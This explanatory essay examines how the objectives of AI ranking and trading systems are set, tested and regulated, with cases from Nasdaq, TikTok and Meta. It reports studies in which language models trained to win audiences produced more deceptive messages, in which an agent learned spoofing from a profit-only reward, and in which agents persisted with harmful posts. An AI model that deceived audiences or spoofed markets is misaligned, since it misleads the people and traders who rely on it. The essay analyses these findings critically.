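The agent's reward combines two measures, which Nasdaq's own researchers define in Kafkes, Puig Ruiz and colleagues (2022), *Applying Artificial Intelligence & Reinforcement Learning Methods Towards Improving Execution Outcomes*. The fill rate is the share of incoming orders, counted in shares of stock, that actually trade. The mark-out is how far the midpoint price moves in the second after a trade, in either direction. If the midpoint goes from $20.00 to $20.01, the mark-out is about 5 basis points, or 0.05%. A large mark-out means that one side would have done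 better to wait. In words, the reward is

λ × (fall in mark-out) + (1 − λ) × (rise in fill rate)

with both changes measured against a simulated 10-millisecond wait.

Suppose a very short wait raises the fill rate by 0.10 but raises the mark-out by 0.05 basis points, while a slightly longer wait raises the fill rate by 0.06 and lowers the mark-out by 0.02 basis points. The very short wait scores higher when λ is below about 0.36, and the longer wait scores higher when λ is above it.

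Kafkes and colleagues' printed formula adds the change in mark-out, which would reward larger price moves. Their text makes clear that they want smaller ones, so the plus sign is presumably a mistake or reflects a sign convention they don't explain.

Unlike a trading firm's profit, this objective covers both sides of each trade. Nasdaq still has a commercial interest in it. Markets Media reports that Nasdaq's chief executive, Adena Friedman, described the order type as "a premium product in terms of pricing", so a higher fill rate would probably bring in more revenue.

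### What the simulation promised

Nasdaq trained the agent in a simulator built from trading in 380 stocks and funds in the first quarter of 2022. The fill rate was 20.3% higher and the mark-out 11.4% lower than with the fixed wait. Nasdaq adds these into a "combined" improvement of 31.7%, but the two percentages are changes in different quantities, so their sum isn't meaningful to investors.

Results also varied widely around the averages. For the median stock, the fill rate improved by 11.8% and the mark-out by 3.8%, but the mark-out got worse for at least a quarter of stocks.

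Learning contributed less to the higher fill rate than the headline result suggests. Kafkes and colleagues compared the agent with simpler timers to check that the gains didn't come merely from waiting less. A fixed wait of 0.25 milliseconds had a higher fill rate than the agent. A timer that switched at random between the permitted values apparently did too, with a gain of roughly 22% on one critic's reading of their chart. Almost any shorter wait would have filled more orders, so the evidence for learning comes from the mark-outs, where the agent clearly beat the shortest fixed wait.

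To simulate trading under a different wait, the simulator drew cancellations at random, based on how often each user had cancelled orders in the past. This method can't capture traders who send different orders because the wait has changed, which is the adaptation the fourth premise is about. The paper also cites "high RMSE values" as evidence that the simulator is accurate, but RMSE measures error, so high values would indicate poor accuracy. The intended term was probably a measure of fit, but as written the claim doesn't help a reader judge the simulator's accuracy.

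Nasdaq used the simulator to test versions of the agent that aimed for the lowest mark-outs, the highest fill rates or a blend of the two, and it chose a blend. This is close to the comparison of objectives needed to support the third premise, but only the blended version went live. The launch replaced a fixed wait with a learned one, so it did not test a change of objective.

### What happened after launch

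Nasdaq introduced the new version between April and mid-May 2024. That June, R. T. Leuchtkafer (2024), who had criticised the proposal from the start, compared Nasdaq's published figures for May with those for March, the last full month of the old version. Fill rates were lower in May for all seven order sizes.

| Order size (shares) | Fill rate, March | Fill rate, May |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 86.0% | 80.0% |
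| 501–1,000 | 51.2% | 47.1% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 41.3% | 36.5% |
| Over 5,000 | 10.9% | 10.3% |

Mark-outs improved for the smallest trades, stayed the same in one category and got worse in the other six. Leuchtkafer puts the cost to investors at about $1.2 million for the month, which he calls a back-of-the-envelope estimate.

These results are a serious reason to doubt the simulation, but they don't show that the agent made things worse, because Nasdaq didn't randomise the change and one month is a short time. Leuchtkafer checked a standard index of market volatility and found similar ranges in both months, which rules out a difference in volatility as the explanation but doesn't rule out other causes.

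The mix of orders may have changed, for example. Suppose 60 of every 100 orders trade under the old wait. The new wait raises this to 62 and attracts 20 difficult orders that used to go elsewhere, of which 5 trade. The original users are better off on average, but the overall fill rate has dropped from 60% to 56%. Comparing orders of the same size removes some of this problem, though they can still differ in how hard they are to fill.

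The mark-out figures are weaker evidence than the fill rates. Nasdaq publishes them to one decimal place, and most of the changes are only 0.1 or 0.2. They are also positive or negative depending on whether the price moved for or against the trader whose order was already waiting. The agent's reward penalizes movement in either direction, so the published figures measure a slightly different quantity.

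If the decline was real, the training data might explain it. The 380 stocks and funds in the simulator accounted for 67% of M-ELO volume, but Nasdaq applied the agent to thousands of others. Friedman said on a results call that the order type was a good way to get "a higher fill rate in size", meaning for large orders. She may have been comparing it with other ways of trading rather than with the old version. The SEC's list of comments on the proposal shows six more letters from Leuchtkafer by January 2025 and none from Nasdaq after September 2023.

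Nasdaq could have settled much of this by first introducing the new wait for a random half of stocks. Some traders would have moved orders between the two halves, but comparing the halves would still have been far better than comparing March with May.

### Fixing the objective in a public rule

Nasdaq needed the SEC's permission for the change, so outsiders know more about this objective than about most. According to the SEC's approval order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2023), Nasdaq has committed not to change the agent's objectives, inputs or range of waiting times without further approval. Nasdaq may retrain the agent every week, but it has to discard any retrained version that does worse on the two measures. It must also keep every old version in case the SEC wants to examine it.

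The agent also works within hard constraints. If a stock's price has moved unusually far in the previous three seconds, the software overrides the agent and sets the wait to 12 milliseconds for three quarters of a second. Nasdaq chose the threshold so that this would happen about 1% of the time. The override protects investors when an error by the agent would cost them most, and it works regardless of what the agent has learned.

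Even when a system's rules are public, its behavior still needs to be checked. Nasdaq argued that traders would struggle to manipulate the wait because the agent responds to conditions across the market, not to M-ELO activity in the stock. But the inputs it disclosed include the number of firms placing M-ELO sell orders and the number of M-ELO bids waiting to trade. A trader might be able to influence those inputs in a thinly traded stock, although Nasdaq also pointed out that the reward for shifting the wait by half a millisecond would usually be tiny.

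During the launch, Nasdaq announced that some stocks might temporarily go back to the old 10-millisecond wait, for instance after a corporate action such as a merger. Leuchtkafer also could find nothing in Nasdaq's rulebook that allowed this.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence on algorithmic pricing comes from German petrol stations, which have to report every price change to a public database. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu used these records to study how margins, the difference between the pump price and the wholesale cost, changed.

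They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations that abruptly began to change prices more often, make smaller changes or respond faster to rivals. They treated several such breaks close together as a sign of adoption. A station might have adopted the software because its local market was already changing, so they also used adoption by other stations of the same brand to predict whether it would adopt.

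Margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. In places with two stations, they rose only if both had adopted the software. The increase there was 28% in an early version of the study, which would be about 2 cents on a margin of 8 cents a litre. Margins began to rise roughly a year after adoption, which would fit the software needing time to learn.

Economists would expect this pattern from weaker competition. It is hard to explain by better demand prediction alone, because a station without competitors should then have gained as well. However, some stations the researchers counted as adopters may have changed their pricing for other reasons, and nobody outside the companies could see what the software was maximising. The study also can't show whether one program would have punished another for undercutting, since high prices are possible without punishment, as in Tran and Yu's experiments.

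### Trading apps and their customers

Brokerage apps combine recommender and trading systems. A broker that earns more when its customers trade more has a reason to design its app for engagement, and its customers can lose money as well as time.

Two regulators have tested common design features in randomised experiments on mock trading apps. In the Ontario Securities Commission's experiment, published in 2022, people who earned points for trading made 39% more trades than a control group, even though the points were worth almost nothing. A list of the most-traded stocks increased trading in those stocks by 14%. In 2024 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority reported on a similar experiment with more than 9,000 people, in which push notifications raised the number of trades by 11% and prize draws by 12%.

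Because the features were randomly assigned, these are good estimates of their effects on the mock apps. People may trade more freely there than with their own savings, so the effects on a real app could be smaller. Extra trades aren't always harmful, since a customer might be moving out of a risky position. To measure harm, a broker would have to track its customers' returns after costs and the risk they took.

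The experiments also changed features rather than objectives. Software that chose its notifications to maximise the number of trades would presumably learn to use prompts like these. If it were rewarded for customers' returns after costs, it might send fewer of them, or it might learn to push risky stocks that had recently done well. A broker could compare the two rewards in an ordinary A/B test, which would be much easier than an experiment on a trading agent, because one customer's notifications have little effect on another customer's results.

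### What supervisors can see

Official surveys provide little evidence of how many trading systems learn from rewards. In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of responding financial firms used AI, but that only 2% of the uses they reported made decisions fully autonomously. Those figures cover everything from fraud checks to customer service, so they don't measure how common learning agents are on exchanges. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned the same year that authorities lacked the data to monitor AI use properly.

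In November 2023, Fair Observer's *How AI-Powered Collusion in Stock Trading Could Hurt Price Formation* reported that there was no evidence of AI collusion in financial markets. This was weak reassurance even then, because collusion could be common but hard to recognise. The collusion that Dou and colleagues produced in simulations needs no messages between firms, and order records don't show what reward an agent learned from.

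A trading firm could learn a lot about a new reward by randomly switching between it and the old one and recording profit, cancelled orders and the price movements that followed. It would have little reason to publish the results, because they would help rivals work out its strategy, and if the old reward produced more spoofing, the firm would have documented its own misconduct.

Regulators have more freedom to experiment in public. Between 2016 and 2018, the SEC's Tick Size Pilot widened the minimum price step for about 1,200 smaller companies' shares and compared them with a similar number that kept the old step. A similar trial could test a market rule against spoofing across many firms at once, without requiring any of them to reveal a reward function.

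## Who chooses the objective and what pushes them to change it

Engineers set the weights in a ranking score and the terms in a trading agent's reward, but they answer to managers and owners who judge them by the company's results. The fifth premise is that whoever controls the system has reason to adopt a less harmful objective. The main argument against it is that the company pays for the change while other people get most of the benefit.

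### Why a company may not want to go first

Suppose two rival platforms each earn 100 a year. A platform that switches to a less harmful objective loses 7 of that, 4 because its users move some of their time to the rival and 3 because they spend some of it away from both.

| | B keeps its objective | B changes it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its objective | A 100, B 100 | A 104, B 93 |
| A changes it | A 93, B 104 | A 97, B 97 |

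Each platform earns 7 more by keeping its old objective, whatever the other does. If each change is worth 10 to the public, the public gains 20 when both platforms change, and the companies lose only 6 in total. But neither has a reason to change on its own, and they wouldn't agree to change together either, since each would earn 97 instead of 100. A law that bound both would cost each company 3, rather than the 7 it would lose by changing alone, so a company that expected regulation would want it to cover its rivals too.

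Real losses may be smaller, and some platforms might gain, as X did in Stray and colleagues' experiment. But a company can still reject a change that would benefit it in the long run. Facebook's removal of quality terms looked like a success after a month but a failure after two years, so a manager judged on early figures would have kept the worse feed.

A trading firm that stops spoofing immediately loses the profit from it, and its investors can move to a firm with higher returns. Unlike a recommender platform, it has no audience to lose.

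Competitive pressure also depends on how easily customers can switch. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), five firms run by language models sell the same good for 365 simulated days, and consumers buy from the cheapest firm they can see. Price wars bankrupted many of the firms. Adding three firms designed to keep the market stable cut the bankruptcy rate to 13–20% when consumers could see few firms, but when they could see more, the rate stayed above 65% even with five such firms. Price wars also give buyers low prices, so the simulation is better evidence of how hard restraint is to sustain than of whether it benefits the public.

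### What language models learned from competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a language model to win customers, votes or attention also makes it more deceptive. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

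1. The model writes two messages about the same product, candidate or article.
2. Twenty simulated people, each played by another language model with its own persona, explain what they think of the messages and pick one.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write messages like the majority's choice. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learns to predict the audience's comments.
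4. A stronger model, GPT-4o, compares new messages with the source material and flags harmful ones.

The table gives results for text feedback. A model no better than its untrained version would win 50% of the time.

| Task and model | Wins against untrained version | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
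| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

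The abstract makes the effects sound larger than they are. Its "188.6% more disinformation" is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, about three more per hundred. Its "7.5% engagement boost" refers to a 57.5% win rate, not additional likes or viewing time. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, though these come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

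Some of the increase may not come from competition. With the simpler training method, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose by 57%, from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its win rate barely changed. El and Zou compare the trained models with the same models before training. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would be a better comparison, because it would show how much deception comes from the training itself.

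The persuasion carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, but that test didn't establish whether they preferred it because it was misleading. The simulated customers also never received the product, so they couldn't return it or warn anyone else. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to deceive when its reward counts only the audience's first reaction, but poor evidence about sellers who depend on repeat business.

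*Evolving Deception* (2026) found a similar drift in agents that bid against each other and revised their strategies with winning as the only goal. Honest strategies could also win, but they needed more elaborate arguments and carried over less well to new settings.

### When a less harmful objective pays

The usual reply is that companies care about more than the next click. Users who regret their visits may leave, and Cunningham and colleagues reported that some platforms believe better content keeps people coming back. Advertisers can reduce a company's revenue much faster. In July 2023, after many advertisers had left Twitter, its owner Elon Musk said advertising revenue was down by about half. But advertisers mostly worry about what appears beside their advertisements, so they may not notice a feed that slowly makes people more hostile or keeps them up at night.

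Penalties can make good behaviour profitable, but they change a system's behaviour only if the system learns from them or its owner steps in. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten language-model agents competed for points by choosing what to post, and lost points when a post was removed. More ethical agents tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55, though with only ten agents a correlation that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The researchers calculated that nine of the ten would have scored more by behaving ethically. Gemini 3 Flash nevertheless kept choosing harmful posts after penalties and never recovered its losses.

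Lawsuits have given platforms a stronger incentive to change their objectives. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by dozens of US states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. The company will pay up to $17 billion over ten years, and WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that a judge approved the deal within hours. The payments will average at most $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. A company that expected a new objective to cost 2% of its revenue wouldn't adopt it just to avoid payments of that size. But thousands of other cases against social media companies could raise the total.

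The settlement's terms fit the two-platform example. Meta said the protections would be "truly effective" only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too, according to CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion*. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps, the default daily limit for minors drops from two hours to one. The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that about $5.3 billion of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok joining and together paying the same amount. This suggests that Meta takes the competitive disadvantage seriously, but any company in its position would want its rivals to carry the same burden.

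Liability may also discourage companies from measuring harm. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, describes an internal TikTok review of the case of a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022. He had been in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A company needs such a group to learn whether its changes work, but having one also creates a record of which users didn't get them.

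### Which laws reach the objective

Few laws on feeds and trading specify what the software may maximise. Most regulate what companies disclose, what choices they offer or what damage results.

| Rule | What it regulates | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Disclosure of the main factors in a ranking | In force |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | An option without profiling on the largest platforms | In force |
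| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Assessing and reducing risks, which can include changing the ranking | In force; cases against TikTok and Meta still open |
| EU KIDS Act | Signals used to recommend content to children | Proposed in September 2026 |
| California and New York laws on "addictive feeds" | Personalised feeds for minors | Passed in 2024 |
| US ban on spoofing | Orders placed with intent to cancel | In force |
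| EU Market Abuse Regulation | Orders that mislead other traders | In force |
| SEC proposal on predictive analytics | Software that puts a broker's interests ahead of its customers' | Withdrawn in June 2025 |

The Digital Services Act came closest to addressing a recommender's objective on 6 November 2026, when the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok's "For You" feed. Officials told reporters they knew of no regulator that had previously taken direct action against an engagement-based recommender. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* explains that when a user shows interest in a subject, the feed recommends more of it, even if the subject is sadness or body image.

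The investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. They analysed about 20,000 videos and found that TikTok's "not interested" button stopped working after a while. The Commission keeps its exact tests secret so that platforms can't tailor their feeds to pass them. This secrecy guards against Goodhart's law but also prevents outside researchers from checking the results. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

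The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on users' explicit preferences and stop using viewing time as a signal, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*. This would change the ranking formula itself, but the results are uncertain. Without viewing time, the feed would have little data on people who rarely like or comment. A limit on how many similar videos can appear in a row would address repetition more directly, whatever signals TikTok used.

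The Commission's proposed KIDS Act would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The word "solely" could make the rule easy to satisfy, because a platform could add another signal and give it very little weight. With X's August weights, post B from the first section scores 0.17 and post A scores 0.10. Suppose the platform adds a survey term with weight v, and the model is certain that the viewer wants A and doesn't want B. A would rank above B only if v were above 0.07. With a weight of 0.001, the feed would stay almost the same.

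The Commission has not reached a final decision in any of its addictive-design cases. Its preliminary finding against TikTok in February covers infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission reached similar preliminary conclusions about Facebook and Instagram in July, and by September neither company had offered commitments that would let it close the cases, according to Eunews (2026). The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual revenue. For TikTok's parent company, that would be about $11 billion, based on a reported 2025 revenue target of $186 billion cited in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A fine close to that amount would change the company's calculation far more than Meta's yearly payments.

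American rules for minors mostly do not regulate the objective. Meta's settlement limits how long teenagers can use its apps and gives them the option of a feed that isn't personalised, but the personalised feed can still maximise engagement within the permitted two hours. The California and New York laws generally require parental consent before a platform shows a minor a feed based on personal data. They would therefore restrict a feed personalised to promote calm discussion but could allow one that ranks posts by total likes. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their apps. Such a verdict gives a company a reason to change its design but does not establish which ranking would have been careful enough.

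### Proving intent when a program learned to spoof

The American ban on spoofing depends on the trader's intent. When a program follows fixed instructions, prosecutors can look for that intent in them. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the ban, had hired a programmer who testified that Coscia wanted software that would act as a decoy. Byrd's agent learned to spoof from a reward based only on profit and a charge for messages, so a prosecutor would find no request for a decoy.

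A firm couldn't rely on this defence for long. If its compliance staff noticed the pattern and managers kept running the agent, a court could infer intent from what they knew. Regulators can also punish a firm for failing to supervise its software, without proving that anyone meant to deceive. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals, regardless of intent, though criminal penalties usually require it. Testing whether an agent's profit disappears when other traders can't see its waiting orders would provide useful evidence under that rule.

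For a ban to deter spoofing, the expected penalty also has to exceed the gain. If a spoof earns $40 and regulators catch one in a hundred, a firm that cares only about money will keep spoofing unless the penalty for each spoof caught is more than $4,000.

In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule that would have come closer to regulating objectives. It covered software that predicts, guides or optimises for investors' behaviour, and would have made brokers and investment advisers eliminate or neutralise any conflict that put their own interests ahead of investors'. It would clearly have applied to a broker that trained its notifications to maximise the number of trades, as in the earlier example. Critics objected that the definition was broad enough to include ordinary spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others, and said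 it would issue a new one if it decided to regulate in this area.

### Whose values a better feed would serve

A company or government that changes a feed's ranking to make millions of people less hostile is trying to change their attitudes, and one objection is that nobody elected the engineers who write the ranking. This objection gets stronger as the ranking gets more effective. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranking shifted people's views on current events within weeks, so an owner with political aims could deliberately shift views the same way and call the result prosocial.

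If the governor's allies ran the platform, they could bury the report about her road contract with a rule against anger, without mentioning her. Jia and colleagues' scale of anti-democratic attitudes also requires someone to decide which practices are undemocratic, and a protest movement that broke the law might disagree with the decision.

Defenders of prosocial ranking correctly reply that keeping the present objective is also a choice, since every feed, even a chronological one, favours some posts over others. That doesn't make all the choices equally legitimate. People have more reason to object when a platform sets out to change their opinions than when it changes them as a side effect, because a deliberate attempt will usually be more consistent and harder to notice. This objection applies much less to a rule against spoofing, since a fake order deceives traders whatever their politics.

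Users could choose the objective themselves. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer an option without profiling, but only 0.2% of TikTok users select it, according to an EU official quoted in mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026), an Armenian news report. Some of the others may prefer the personalised feed, and some may not know they have a choice. Facebook's experience with hidden like counts suggests that defaults matter far more than options, so whoever sets the default keeps most of the power over the objective. The option still protects the people who object most strongly, even if few use it.

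Outside organisations could also supply the rankings, as they already can on Bluesky. A newspaper, a church and a university might each offer a feed, so no single company would decide what everyone sees. But an organisation funded by advertising would have the same reason to maximise engagement as the platform does now. People might also pick rankings that favour their own side. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what readers said they wanted, the timeline contained less anger and hostility, but also fewer tweets from readers' political opponents.

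Under public deliberation, a randomly selected group of citizens would choose the default after hearing evidence and discussing it. In 2022 Meta brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality, though it didn't have to follow their advice. An assembly could settle questions that experiments can't, such as whether a fall of 0.03 standard deviations in polarisation is worth 2% less time on the platforms and a slightly worse experience. Its decisions would have little effect if the company could choose the question and ignore the answer.

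### What free-speech law allows

In the United States, a government can't simply make platforms adopt the objective it prefers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that choosing and ranking other people's posts is generally protected expression, and that a state may not override those choices to create what it considers a better balance of views. A law that required feeds to reward approval from both parties would probably be unconstitutional under that ruling.

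The Court left open whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and applies no standards of the platform's own. If it doesn't cover such a feed, states may be able to restrict pure engagement ranking more easily than a feed built around chosen values. A rule against using viewing time to rank posts might also be easier to defend than a rule against sad or angry posts, because it applies whatever the posts are about.

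In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law on minors' feeds stand for the time being, but blocked a provision that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. Eleven months later, Meta agreed in its settlement to stop displaying like counts on minors' posts. Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, quoted by WYSO, said that some of the changes Meta accepted would have been hard to obtain through legislation.
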